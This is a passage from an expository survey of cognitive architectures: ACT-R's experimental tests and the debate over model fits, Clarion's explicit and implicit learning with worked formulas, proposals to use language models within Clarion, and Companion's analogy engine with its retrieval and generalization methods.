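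Participants were indeed slower when the fan was larger. Practice made them faster on all the sentences, until they recognized high-fan sentences more quickly than they had first recognized low-fan ones. The fan effect shrank but did not disappear. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers to fit these data, F and a constant 597 milliseconds for reading the words and pressing a key. Since these only stretch and shift the predicted curve, they do not affect the correlation. The shape of the curve came from values set in earlier work.

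A second experiment seemed at first to count against ACT-R's assumption that the mind fires one rule at a time. Schumacher and colleagues asked people to name which of three tones they heard and to press a key to indicate which of three positions they saw. Practised participants took 445 milliseconds for the tones and 279 for the positions when they did the tasks separately, and 456 and 283 when they did both at once, so the tasks hardly interfered with each other.

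Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, showed that ACT-R could account for people doing two well-practised tasks at once with little delay, even though it applies only one rule at a time. When one task responds to a tone and the other to a position, the tone takes longer to detect, so the tasks usually need a rule at different moments, and separate modules do the rest of the work. In ACT-R, two such tasks can delay each other by at most 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine and colleagues later estimated the worst delay at probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, though their data did not exclude 50, and argued against any central bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues concede that the brain also has direct connections that bypass the rules, and that ACT-R may need to include them. Adding them would probably improve the theory, but would also make the 50-millisecond limit harder to refute.

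The third test used brain scans. Qin and colleagues taught people an artificial algebra with made-up symbols. Participants solved equations in their heads, in zero, one or two steps, and then keyed in the answers. The researchers scanned them on the first and fifth days of practice. They had matched three buffers to brain regions in advance, and assumed that a region's signal would grow with the time its buffer was busy:

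- **Retrieval buffer, prefrontal cortex.** The signal should be flat for problems with no steps, which require no retrieval, and grow with the number of steps. It should shrink with practice, because each retrieval speeds up from an estimated 650 milliseconds to 334.
- **Imaginal buffer, parietal cortex.** The signal should grow with the number of steps but hardly change with practice, since people still have to picture the same equations.
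- **Manual buffer, motor cortex.** Only the timing of the signal should change, because the key presses are the same in every condition.

All three predictions held. Matching the exact curves required fitting three numbers per region, but the model alone predicted the order of the peaks and the relative sizes of the signals, so the results could have contradicted it.

A fourth match, between rule selection and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, was less successful. In ACT-R, rules fire at a roughly constant rate, even between problems, so the signal in the basal ganglia should have stayed level. It rose during problems on the first day but not on the fifth. Anderson and colleagues suspected a connection with learning new rules, but had no theory to explain it.

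### Driving models and tutoring systems

Other models simulate everyday tasks with these modules. Ritter and colleagues describe how Dario Salvucci gave ACT-R the knowledge to drive a simulated car and, later, to dial a telephone. The combined model predicts how much dialling disturbs driving. Researchers have also used ACT-R to represent the effects of fatigue, stress and caffeine.

The most useful products of the theory are probably its tutoring systems, which teach school mathematics and programming. These contain a version of ACT-R modified to compare the student's steps with the rules for a correct solution, instead of solving the problem for the student, so the tutor can respond to a wrong step as it happens. In one set of studies, students took a third of the time to reach the same level as with conventional teaching, and in another they did better on standardized tests. These results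 support the idea that a skill consists of many small rules that people can learn one by one. They provide much less evidence about the activation formulas, since a tutor can recognize a wrong step in algebra without predicting how long a retrieval takes.

### The dispute over good fits

Researchers disagree about how much a close match between a model and human data proves. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that it proves little by itself, because a theory that could have matched every plausible outcome gains no support from matching the one observed. They say readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how precise the data are, and whether any other result was likely.

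ACT-R is open to this criticism because modellers can adjust it in two ways. They can change its numerical parameters, and in the example of the colleague's name, raising the threshold from −1 to 0 cuts the chance of recall from 62% to 12% with the same history of use. They also write the chunks and rules for each task by hand, and different rules can produce quite different times. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) describe the resulting freedom in integrated theories as extreme. Critics had raised the same problem, irrelevant specification, about Soar.

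Anderson and colleagues deny that fitting parameters would let ACT-R match any possible data, but they agree that it would be best to stop estimating parameters. They therefore fix as many as possible beforehand. The 50-millisecond cycle, the decay rate of 0.5 and the times for hand movements stay the same across models, so modelers cannot tune them to suit a single experiment.

They also tried to do without the handwritten rules. Sixteen people learned a simplified version of a US Navy radar task, where they identified aircraft on a screen by clicking on them, reading data and pressing a series of keys. Over two days, they improved from 12.1 correct identifications per six-minute session to 30.4, out of a possible 32. The model received the same 13 instructions in simplified English. It began with general rules for following instructions and gradually merged them into rules for the radar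 task, while also learning where things were on the screen. Anderson and colleagues estimated just two numbers from the data, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a term on the screen. The model's improvement was close to the participants' in each part of the task. For instance, the model's interval before the last key press fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.3.

This is a much harder test than fitting a single curve, although the model had some help. Someone had to translate the instructions into the simplified English, and the model's memory of them was perfect. The comparison of eye movements left out the 51% of human glances that went to empty parts of the screen or away from it, because the model never produces such glances.

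Other researchers have proposed more general remedies. Howes and colleagues propose calculating which strategy works best within the limits of the architecture and the task, and predicting that people will use it. This gives modellers less freedom to pick whichever strategy fits the data. Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed in 2015 to measure a model's flexibility by the share of all possible results that it can produce. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, dispute that this reliably measures how convincing a fit is.

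The criticism therefore applies less to ACT-R's memory formulas, which have worked on many tasks with mostly the same settings, than to large models with rules written for one experiment. Even a perfect fit would not show that ACT-R is a good basis for general intelligence. Ritter and colleagues observe that researchers have generally reused the architecture but not the knowledge in earlier models, and they list combining multiple models as future work. ACT-R models have driven cars, solved equations and recognized sentences, but mostly as separate programs.

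### Recent work and language models

Psychologists and computer scientists still use ACT-R to model people, including people who interact with AI. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), for example, uses it to study the strategies of players who cooperate with an AI partner in the game PigChase.

Others use the theory to study language models. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models show memory effects known from people, with ACT-R's activation formula as a guide. The model receives the facts to be remembered in its input text. The words of each fact correspond to a chunk, and the words of a test question correspond to the items that spread activation. The researchers cannot measure ACT-R activation in the model, so they use its output probabilities to calculate how strongly it favours "old" over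 "new" as a description of the test item. They do not assume that this score works like activation inside the model. A match with human results would therefore be a match in behaviour, and Roberts and Pashler's questions about good fits would also apply to it.

Developers of language agents have borrowed from ACT-R more loosely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, credits ACT-R with the idea that stored items should lose activation over time. Fan and Lan point out that fixed formulas in ACT-R determine whether a fact comes to mind and how quickly, while in many recent agents a trained controller decides when to store, retrieve and discard memories. They would like agents to combine the two approaches, using a rule that weighs the time a retrieval would take, the value of the memory and the value of the action it would support before adding the memory to the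 model's limited context.

ACT-R and Soar also keep their types of memory separate by design, so a rule for action cannot silently corrupt a stored record. According to *Always-On Agents*, much recent work has rebuilt the same types of memory without the controls that made them safe to use.

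## Clarion and the interaction of explicit and implicit knowledge

Soar and ACT-R both separate knowledge of how to act from knowledge of facts. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, further divides both kinds into *explicit* knowledge, which people can put into words, and *implicit* knowledge, which they largely cannot. Clarion, the architecture he has developed since the 1990s, has separate mechanisms for explicit and implicit knowledge.

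Experiments on sequence learning illustrate the difference between explicit and implicit knowledge. In 1993, Curran and Keele showed people an X that moved among four positions in a repeating sequence, and measured how quickly they responded to each position. People responded faster as they learned the sequence, even if they were not very aware that they had learned anything.

In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) argues that neural networks suit implicit knowledge and symbolic rules suit explicit knowledge. The units inside a network help to produce an answer but usually mean nothing individually, which fits knowledge that people cannot inspect, while the parts of a rule are readable. Networks respond quickly and can learn by trial and error with no prior knowledge, but only gradually. Rules take longer to apply but are more precise, and a system can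 adopt one in a single step.

A mind with both explicit and implicit knowledge can use each to train the other. Instructions can become habits, and a skill learned by trial and error can become a rule that the learner can state. Sun emphasizes the second route because it lets a system acquire explicit knowledge that nobody gave it.

### Four subsystems, each with two levels

Clarion has four subsystems, and each has an explicit level above an implicit one:

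| Subsystem | What it does | Explicit level | Implicit level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses actions | Rules for action | Networks that estimate the value of each action |
| Non-action-centred | Stores facts and experiences, and reasons with them | Concepts and rules that link them | Networks that associate features |
| Motivational | Supplies reasons to act | Goals | Drives, such as hunger |
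| Metacognitive | Monitors and adjusts the other three | Rules for regulation | Networks that regulate without stated rules |

Clarion links its two levels by connecting each concept's node at the explicit level to nodes for the concept's features at the implicit level. The node for a particular table might connect to "large", "white" and "four legs". Activating the table's node activates these features, which partly activate other concepts that share them. Clarion can therefore detect that two things are similar without a rule defining them as similar.

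The action-centred subsystem usually directs the non-action-centred one. One of its possible actions is to have the other subsystem reason about a question, and working memory carries the question and the answer between them.

### How a successful action becomes a rule

Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, describe *bottom-up learning*, in which a rule grows out of a skill:

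1. **Choosing an action.** A network receives the features of the current situation and estimates the value of each possible action. Clarion picks an action partly at random, favouring those with higher values.
2. **Correcting the network.** Clarion observes the result and adjusts the network to reduce its error.
3. **Extracting a rule.** If the result is good enough, and no rule yet covers this action in this situation, Clarion creates one.
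4. **Refining the rule.** Later results make the rule broader or narrower, or lead Clarion to delete it.

The correction in step 2 uses *Q-learning*, a close relative of the method in Soar. The error is

E = r + γQ* − Q

where Q (the estimate for the chosen action), r (the reward) and γ are as in Soar's formula, and Q* is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. Clarion extracts a rule if E is above a threshold.

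Suppose a simulated vehicle is crossing a minefield. A mine is near on its left, its target is to the right, and the vehicle turns right. The network had valued this turn at 0.4. The turn brings no immediate reward, but the best action in the new situation has a value of 0.7. With γ at 0.9, E is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23. If the threshold is 0.1, Clarion creates the rule *if a mine is near on the left and the target is to the right, turn right*.

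Actions pass this test by turning out better than the network estimated. Once the network's estimates are accurate, E is close to zero even for good actions, so rules form mainly while the system is still improving. In tasks with immediate feedback, Clarion can test the reward itself instead.

To refine the rule, Clarion counts how often turning right under a given condition has passed the test (P) and how often it has failed (N). It estimates the success rate as

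S = (P + 1) / (P + N + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a condition with very few trials from looking perfect or hopeless. The *information gain* of condition A over condition B is then

IG(A, B) = log₂ S(A) − log₂ S(B)

A gain of 1 means that the action succeeds twice as often under A as under B.

Clarion broadens a rule if its condition does clearly better than taking the action in every situation, and if allowing one more value in the condition would do no harm. For example, a rule for turning right with 5 successes and 1 failure has an S of 6/8, or 0.75. Turning right in all situations has 11 successes and 19 failures, so its S is 12/32, or 0.375, and the rule's gain over it is 1. A version of the rule that also allows the target to be straight ahead has 9 successes and 1 failure, so its S is 0.83 and its gain over the current rule is 0.15. If the threshold for the first gain is 0.5, Clarion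 adopts the broader version and starts counting again.

Now suppose the broader rule succeeds twice and fails four times, which lowers S to 0.375. Over the same period, turning right in all situations succeeds 5 times and fails 9 times, which also gives 0.375, so the rule's gain falls to 0. Both of the rule's successes and none of its failures came when the target was to the right. A version without "straight ahead" therefore has an S of 0.75 and a gain of 1 over the broader rule, so Clarion narrows the condition again. If narrowing leaves a feature with no permitted value, Clarion deletes the rule.

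In the sequence task, Clarion might first extract the rule "after 1 2 3 2 3 comes 4" and then find that the first position makes no difference.

### Learning from instructions and combining the levels

In *top-down learning*, someone gives Clarion a rule. The rule guides its actions, and the network trains on those actions until it can choose them without the rule.

At each step, both levels may propose an action. One way to settle the matter is to pick a level at random, with a probability that depends on how successful each has been:

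Probability of using the network = w₁s₁ / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the success rates of the network and the rules, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. With equal weights and success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the network selects the action a fifth of the time. If practice raises the network's success rate to 0.8, it selects the action half the time. Clarion can also add the two levels' values for each action before choosing one, so a rule against an action can veto it.

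Wilson and colleagues used Clarion to model an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, in which people solved problems such as C + 3 = F. One group practised the same 12 problems 36 times and another practised 72 problems 6 times, so both groups solved 432. Both then had to solve 12 new problems. The Clarion model starts with a rule for counting up through the alphabet, which takes longer for larger numbers, while its network takes the same time for any number. Practice on the same 12 problems lets the network take over from the counting rule, but only the rule applies directly to new ones.

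### Drives, goals and rewards

Reinforcement learning needs rewards, which the programmer provides in most experiments. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, objects that this doesn't explain where an agent in the natural world would get its feedback. Clarion addresses this problem with its motivational subsystem. Clarion also models where goals come from, whereas programmers usually give Soar and ACT-R models their starting goal.

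Clarion has bodily drives, such as those for food, water and avoiding harm, and social drives, including achievement, affiliation, power, autonomy and deference. The strength of a drive depends on the agent's needs and situation, so a slightly hungry agent may still eat if food is close by. The metacognitive subsystem selects a goal that would satisfy the active drives, and the action-centred subsystem chooses actions to reach it. The metacognitive subsystem then calculates how far the drives are satisfied overall, and the result becomes the reward r in the learning formula. Goals belong to the explicit level because they need to be more stable than drives, as an agent whose goal changed with every small change in hunger would finish very little.

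Sun also explains personality by differences in how strongly the same situation activates each drive in different people. In 2009, Wilson, Sun and Mathews used Clarion to explain why people perform worse under pressure. In their model, anxiety upsets the balance between the explicit and implicit levels.

Sun expects human-like drives to make an AI system's behaviour more consistent and its values closer to human ones. There is some reason for doubt, since the drives include power and autonomy, and people with strong drives for these do not always serve others' interests.

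### Comparisons with human learners

Curran and Keele's sequence experiment compared three groups: people who knew the sequence in advance, people who became more aware of it as they practised, and people who became less aware of it. The groups performed differently when the sequence was their only task, but not when they also had to do a second task. This fits the idea that distraction interferes with explicit knowledge, and that people then rely on implicit knowledge.

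The Clarion model reproduced this pattern. To simulate the group that knew the sequence, Wilson and colleagues put the sequence into the model's explicit level at the start. For the other two groups, they set the threshold for learning rules lower to represent more awareness and higher to represent less. They converted the model's errors into response times with a linear formula.

In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) presented Clarion as a model of how skills develop. Their best-known test of it is a task of navigating a simulated minefield. In a 2001 study, they compared ten people with ten runs of the model in each experiment. Some people navigated while doing a second task, and others had to put their reasoning into words. The second task significantly worsened performance for both people and the model (p < .01) and also affected later performance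 on a transfer test (p < .05). Verbalizing improved performance for both over four days (p < .01). None of these effects differed significantly between people and the model.

These results support the claim that explicit rules add something to trial-and-error learning. They are weaker evidence that Clarion matches people closely, because comparing two groups of ten can easily miss a moderate difference. The modellers also represented the second task by making rules harder to learn, and verbalizing by making rule learning more active. If rules help at all in the minefield, each change would push the model's results in the observed direction.

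In *Musings on the utility and challenges of cognitive unification*, Ronaldo Vigo (2018), a cognitive scientist at Ohio University, raises a related complaint about Sun's 2016 book on Clarion. He wanted to see simulations that fail when they start from assumptions that are wrong according to Clarion. Roberts and Pashler raised the same worry about flexible models. Sun argues in the book that Clarion does not have exceedingly many adjustable parameters compared with other models, but Vigo thinks this misses the point because the other models may also have too many.

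### Incubation and insight

People sometimes solve a problem after setting it aside, an effect called *incubation*. In 2010, Sébastien Hélie and Sun proposed an explanation based on Clarion. The explicit level first gathers and analyses information about the problem, then passes it to the implicit level, which continues working without the person's awareness. When a possible solution emerges, the explicit level checks it. If it fails, the information goes back to the implicit level and the process repeats.

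According to *Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?*, Hélie and Sun's model accounted for results from three kinds of experiment. In one, a break helped people recognize rare words. In another, people recalled additional words after a break. In the third, people had to explain why a man who wanted a glass of water no longer wanted it after seeing a shotgun. The answer is that he had hiccups, and the fright cured them. In the two memory tasks, unconscious work retrieves distant memories, and in the puzzle the model explores unlikely explanations. A Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release, *New Psychology Theory Enables Computers To Mimic Human Creativity*, describes the model's results as nearly identical to people's in several aspects of problem solving.

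Independent research supports part of this explanation. In *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, Gilhooly (2016) reviewed experiments on incubation and concluded that unconscious work explains it better than two alternatives: that people secretly return to the problem during the break, or that the break helps them forget unhelpful ideas.

It is less clear whether a theory with two kinds of process adds anything. In *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, a commentary on Gilhooly's review, Yuan and Shen (2016) suggested that it does. Gilhooly (2017) doubted this in *Response*, because people by definition do not consciously work on the problem during incubation, so only unconscious processes should be active. This objection is less of a problem for Hélie and Sun's theory, in which the explicit level operates before and after the break.

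### Whether there are really two levels

A more basic objection is that explicit and implicit knowledge may differ only in degree. Vigo finds both terms poorly defined. Sun himself describes explicit processes as "relatively accessible" to consciousness and implicit ones as less so. A person may be able to state half of a rule, or state it only after some thought. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* also argues that interpreting a problem is not specific to either intuitive or analytic thinking, and that reinterpreting one can involve both implicit and explicit processing.

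Clarion can accommodate degrees of awareness because it combines contributions from both levels in varying proportions. Sun's case for two levels rests on differences in their access to consciousness, in how they represent knowledge, and in how they learn, with gradual adjustment in one and sudden changes in the other.

However, a single system might produce the same behaviour if some of its knowledge were more accessible than the rest. Wilson and colleagues compare their results for the sequence and alphabet tasks with those of ACT-R models of the same experiments, and ACT-R isn't divided into two levels. Clarion's success therefore shows that two levels are sufficient to perform these tasks as people do, but not that they are necessary.

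### Planning without Soar's problem spaces

Clarion has nothing like the search that Soar starts automatically at an impasse. This matters most for unfamiliar puzzles, where an agent has no experience to draw on and a wrong move may have serious consequences.

Sun replies that Soar needs a lot of initial knowledge about states and operators, while Clarion can learn from its own actions. In 2000, Sun and Chad Sessions showed that explicit plans can emerge from reinforcement learning in a neural network. Sun adds that the explicit level can carry out standard search methods, such as following one line of moves to its end before trying another. Clarion also has networks that predict the result of an action, so it can simulate a sequence of moves without carrying them out.

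The first reply works well for tasks an agent can repeat, but not for a problem it must solve on its first attempt, because the plan emerges only with practice. The second reply shows that Clarion can search if someone gives it a suitable method, whereas in Soar the architecture itself determines when a search begins and what happens to the result.

### Language models as the implicit level

Sun acknowledges serious shortcomings in the existing Clarion. It has little knowledge, especially implicit knowledge, because its small networks cannot hold anything like the range of human intuition. It cannot converse in ordinary language, and its two levels interact in only a few ways.

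As a remedy, Sun proposes replacing the small networks with language models. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that these models correspond well to human intuition and instinct. They learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, much as people form intuitions from repeated experience. Separate models, each trained further for its job, would handle action, reasoning, drives and regulation. The explicit level would prompt them, check their answers and overrule them when necessary.

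Sun gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a knife in an unfamiliar house. The explicit level has no relevant rule, so it prompts the action-centred subsystem's language model, which recommends thinking first. The non-action-centred subsystem's model then suggests trying the kitchen, and working memory passes this suggestion back. The agent goes there and repeats the process to narrow the search. Finding and delivering the knife satisfies its drive for achievement, and the resulting reward trains the language model. Clarion can then extract a rule from what the model has learned. Sun specifies the design and gives worked examples, but reports no experiment on the complete design.

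Some language models now reason very well step by step, which looks more like explicit thought than intuition. Sun replies to this objection that people can train their intuition too, as when a chess master sees a good move before analysing it. Good performance on reasoning tasks therefore does not prove that the process is explicit. But this reply also weakens the case for a separate explicit level. If trained intuition can account for good reasoning, reasoning tests cannot establish that a language model needs a symbolic component, and the case must depend on other benefits, such as reliability or rules that people can inspect.

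Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, carried out a small test of these benefits. They used SBERT, a much smaller model related to today's language models, on a dataset of 2,467 essays to judge whether the writers were high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. To extract rules, they hid a few words at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. They turned the phrases that mattered most into rules for or against openness, which an essay with similar phrases would trigger.

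The full paper, in the proceedings of the cognitive modelling conference ICCM (2025), gives three examples in which adding the rules helped. Correct answers rose from 311 to 315 out of 494 essays, from 294 to 298 out of 494, and from 154 to 156 out of 247. Gains this small could easily be due to chance, particularly in examples chosen because the rules had helped. The rules applied to between 17% and 47% of the essays, where they gave a readable reason for the prediction. Learning went in only one direction, because the network stayed fixed after its initial training and did not learn from the rules.

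## Companion and reasoning by analogy over symbolic descriptions

Soar, ACT-R and Clarion use general rules. Companion, which Kenneth Forbus and his colleagues develop at Northwestern University, mostly reasons from one particular case to another. To solve a physics problem, it retrieves the worked solution to a similar problem and adapts it. *Analogies versus Rules in Cognitive Architecture* (Forbus, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2020) argues that analogy might be better at much of the reasoning that other architectures do with rules. A past case can suggest an explanation even if nobody knows the general law behind it. The case also doesn't have to match the new situation completely, which is why Langley recommends analogy for understanding stories.

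In *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) base Companion's design on two hypotheses. The first is that analogy is central to human thought, from seeing to changing one's theories. The second is that people usually think about continuous things in *qualitative* terms. For example, a cook can tell that the water in a pan is getting hotter without knowing its temperature.

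Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs (2008) observe that all the intelligent systems found in nature are very social. People cannot open each other's heads to correct a mistake, so they teach each other by talking and drawing. Forbus wants "software social organisms" that learn in the same way and work with people over long periods as collaborators. In *Software Social Organisms*, Forbus (2016) argues that no single test could measure progress towards this. He would judge such systems as apprentices, by how they communicate, how many subjects they can tackle and how much they come to know.

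### Structure-mapping theory

Companion's account of analogy comes from *structure-mapping theory*, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. The theory assumes that people describe situations with objects, their attributes ("the sun is yellow") and relations ("the planet revolves around the sun"). *Higher-order relations* hold between whole statements, as when one event causes another.

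An analogy matches a familiar situation, the *base*, with a less familiar one, the *target*. The match has to meet four conditions:

- **One-to-one correspondence.** Each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target.
- **Parallel connectivity.** If two statements correspond, so do their parts.
- **Identical relations.** "Attracts" normally corresponds only to "attracts". Dimensions are an exception, so pressure can correspond to temperature if a larger match supports it.
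- **Systematicity.** A connected system of relations, especially one held together by higher-order relations such as causes, is better than the same number of isolated matches.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the first two with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido corresponds to Fluffy because both chase, and Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky because both are chased. Fluffy cannot also correspond to herself, although that would be a perfect match of objects.

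### The engine at work on the sun and the atom

The *structure-mapping engine* is a program that finds such matches. Brian Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner first described it in 1986, and Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, explain the current version. Suppose it receives these two descriptions:

| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
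|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's attraction causes the revolving | The nucleus's attraction causes the revolving |
| The sun's mass is greater than the planet's | The nucleus's mass is greater than the electron's |
| The sun's temperature is greater than the planet's | The electron attracts the nucleus |
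| The sun's greater mass causes it to stay almost still | |
| The sun is yellow | |

1. **Local matches.** The engine pairs all statements that have the same relation, and then their parts, without checking whether the pairs are compatible. The sun's attraction pairs with both attractions in the atom, so the sun corresponds to the nucleus in one pair and to the electron in the other. The sun's greater mass and its greater temperature both pair with the nucleus's greater mass. Both causal statements about the sun pair with the one about the atom.
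2. **Consistent groups.** The engine discards pairs whose parts cannot correspond. "Greater mass causes stillness" cannot match "attraction causes revolving", because a difference in mass is not an attraction. The remaining pairs form four groups, called *kernels*. The largest contains the causal statement, the attraction, the revolving, and the pairs sun–nucleus and planet–electron. The others match mass with mass, temperature with mass, and the sun's attraction with the electron's.
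3. **Scoring.** Each match passes some of its score down to the matches between its parts. Suppose every match starts with 1 point and passes half its score to each match directly below it. The largest group then scores 9. Without the causal statement it would score 6, so this one match adds three points. This is how the engine implements systematicity.
4. **Merging.** The engine starts with the highest-scoring group and adds others that are consistent with it. It adds the match between the two masses. It leaves out the temperature match, because the nucleus's greater mass already has a partner, and the match that makes the sun an electron.
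5. **Candidate inferences.** The engine looks for base statements that connect to the match but have no counterpart in the target, and carries them over. Here it infers that the nucleus stays almost still because of its greater mass. It does not infer that the nucleus is yellow, because the sun's colour is not connected to the shared relations.

The inference about the nucleus is correct, but the engine does not check its inferences, so another part of the system has to test them. If the base had also stated that gravity causes the sun's attraction, the engine would have proposed that the force inside the atom is gravity, when it is actually electrical.

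The local matches happen in parallel, without the tight memory limit of Hummel and Holyoak's LISA. Some psychological evidence supports starting with a match that has no direction. People who had to answer within half a second rated metaphors such as "some salesmen are bulldozers" no more comprehensible than nonsensical reversals such as "some bulldozers are salesmen". They rejected scrambled sentences at the same speed, so they had processed the meaning. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the forward version. The engine also led to the correct prediction that people are quicker to say that two things differ when they are very dissimilar, but quicker to name a difference when they are very similar, because naming one requires a completed match.

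### The cost of fast matching

Finding the best possible match can take exponentially longer as descriptions grow. The engine avoids this by never reconsidering a group after adding it, so its running time grows at worst in proportion to n² log n, where n is the number of items. In 2013, Grootswagers tested a program of this kind on artificial pairs of descriptions, and it found the same match as an exhaustive search 87.5% of the time.

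The shortcut does less well on large descriptions. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, compared the engine with their own program on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier research with the engine. Their program was 5 to 15 times faster, though this may be partly because it is written in C++ and the engine in Lisp. On 1,137 pairs of physics problems, their program's matches scored 34% to 42% higher than the engine's on the engine's own measure, even after they removed correspondences that the engine would forbid. Their program did slightly worse than the engine on small geometric problems. The engine evidently misses many good correspondences in large descriptions, the kind a broadly knowledgeable system would need to compare.

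### Retrieving cases and forming generalizations

A system with thousands of stored cases cannot run the full engine on all of them. Companion therefore retrieves cases in two stages, using a program called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"). The first stage lists how often each relation and attribute occurs in each description. It then multiplies the corresponding numbers in two lists and adds the results to get a rough estimate of how well the descriptions would match. This is quick, but it treats "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" as identical. The second stage runs the full engine on the case with the highest estimate and up to two others.

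People make similar errors. They are often reminded of cases that only look like the present one, and reject them after comparing the relations.

Companion learns concepts with a program called SAGE, which compares each new example with what it has already stored under the same label. If the match scores above a threshold, SAGE merges the example into a *generalization*, a description in which every statement has a probability. Suppose the first four examples of "bird" are a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch, and three of them are brown. The generalization gives "sings" a probability of 1 and "is brown" a probability of 0.75. Adding a yellow songbird would lower the probability of "is brown" to 0.6. A stork is too different to merge, so SAGE stores it separately, and a heron may later merge with it to form a second generalization about tall, long-legged birds. One concept can therefore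 cover several kinds of example without a definition that fits them all.

In one test, this method correctly classified 62% of geographical features, such as bays and isthmuses, in a strategy game. Accuracy rose to 77% when SAGE also learned from *near misses*, examples that closely resemble a concept but belong to a different one. Other architectures can use the same programs. For example, *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (2022) describes a concept memory that combines the structure-mapping engine with SAGE.

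The method is still far from human breadth. Forbus and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that covering even a reasonable fraction of a college graduate's knowledge would take at least 2 million sets of generalizations, built from at least 45 million examples.

### Agents, knowledge and self-monitoring

Each Companion consists of several programs, or *agents*, that run in parallel. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) explains that agents handle different jobs, such as understanding sketches or strategic reasoning, and that each has its own copy of the reasoning engine. Developers can add an ability by adding a type of agent. Forbus and Hinrichs say they chose this organization mainly for engineering reasons, so it is not a theory of how the mind divides its work.

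Companion starts with a large store of knowledge. In 2017 this was the contents of Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in logical form, with additions for language, space and the plans that control Companion itself. The 2024 system uses a knowledge base called NextKB. Forbus and Hinrichs justify starting with this knowledge by arguing that a system that learns each task from scratch has to learn many separate things at once, so it needs far more examples than a person does.

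Companion monitors its own work partly through the engine's scores. When it decides which of two pictures is more like a third, it chooses the one with the higher score if the difference is clear. If the scores are close, it redescribes the pictures and compares them again. Forbus and Hinrichs think that a person's sense that one option "looks right" may be a signal of this kind. In another experiment, Companion stored an emotional appraisal with each memory of solving a problem. It could then appraise a problem that resembled an earlier failure as daunting before analyzing it, and mastering the problem changed the appraisal.

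The plan to make Companions lasting collaborators has progressed less. In *Self-Modeling in Companion Cognitive Systems*, Forbus and Hinrichs (2004) intended Companions to run for weeks and months at a time. Thirteen years later they listed this as an open problem and admitted that they still started Companions for experiments and shut them down afterwards. They thought the most promising solution was for a Companion to build a good model of its own reasoning and learning.

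### Experiments on puzzles, physics and games

The most detailed test of the engine used Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the image missing from a grid. In *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning*, Lovett and Forbus (2017) combined the engine with CogSketch, a program that describes drawings in terms such as "above" and "inside". For most problems, their model compares the images within each of the top rows to find a pattern, then compares these patterns to find what they share. It applies the shared pattern to the bottom row to work out the missing image.

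The model solved 56 of the 60 problems, slightly more than a group of college students, whose score was equivalent to 54. Lovett and Forbus placed it at the 75th percentile of American adults by norms from 1993, while Gentner and Forbus give the 61st. The four problems it failed were among the six hardest for people. On 31 of the larger problems, four features of the model's solutions, such as whether it had to regroup the shapes, accounted for 67% of the variation in how hard people found them. This figure is somewhat inflated, because Lovett and Forbus reached it after trying two other sets of features that fitted less well. The model used only part of Companion, so the result supports the theory of analogy more than the whole architecture.

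Full Companions have learned to solve advanced high-school physics problems. The Educational Testing Service, an American exam developer, helped supply problems and worked solutions. Companion retrieved a solved problem, matched its events to those of the new one and carried over the relevant equations as candidate inferences. It could combine two simple solutions to solve a more complex problem. It filled some gaps with qualitative knowledge, such as the fact that a ball thrown upwards has zero velocity at the top of its path. Within physics, Companion transferred its knowledge in six ways. To carry knowledge over to a different branch of physics, it built up a lasting table of correspondences between the two branches over several problems.

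After studying teaching materials made up of sketches and simplified English texts, a Companion correctly answered 11 of 14 questions from a New York state school examination. The test was small, and people had simplified the English, but Companion processed the language automatically.

Companions have learned simple games through language and sketches. In Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, a Companion improved its play by extracting causal knowledge from text about the game. Companions can also transfer knowledge between games by matching their basic terms and then importing the rest. Forbus and Hinrichs give no scores for these games in their overview, so it is hard to compare Companion with Soar's Rosie.

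### The dispute over hand-chosen descriptions

Whoever wrote the descriptions of the sun and the atom already knew which relations mattered. Critics of programs like the engine argue that choosing the description is most of the work of making an analogy. Douglas Hofstadter's research group holds that people build their descriptions while they compare, so perceiving and matching cannot be separate steps. The group's program Copycat answers questions such as "abc is to abd as iijjkk is to what?" and may group the repeated letters while it is still matching parts of the strings.

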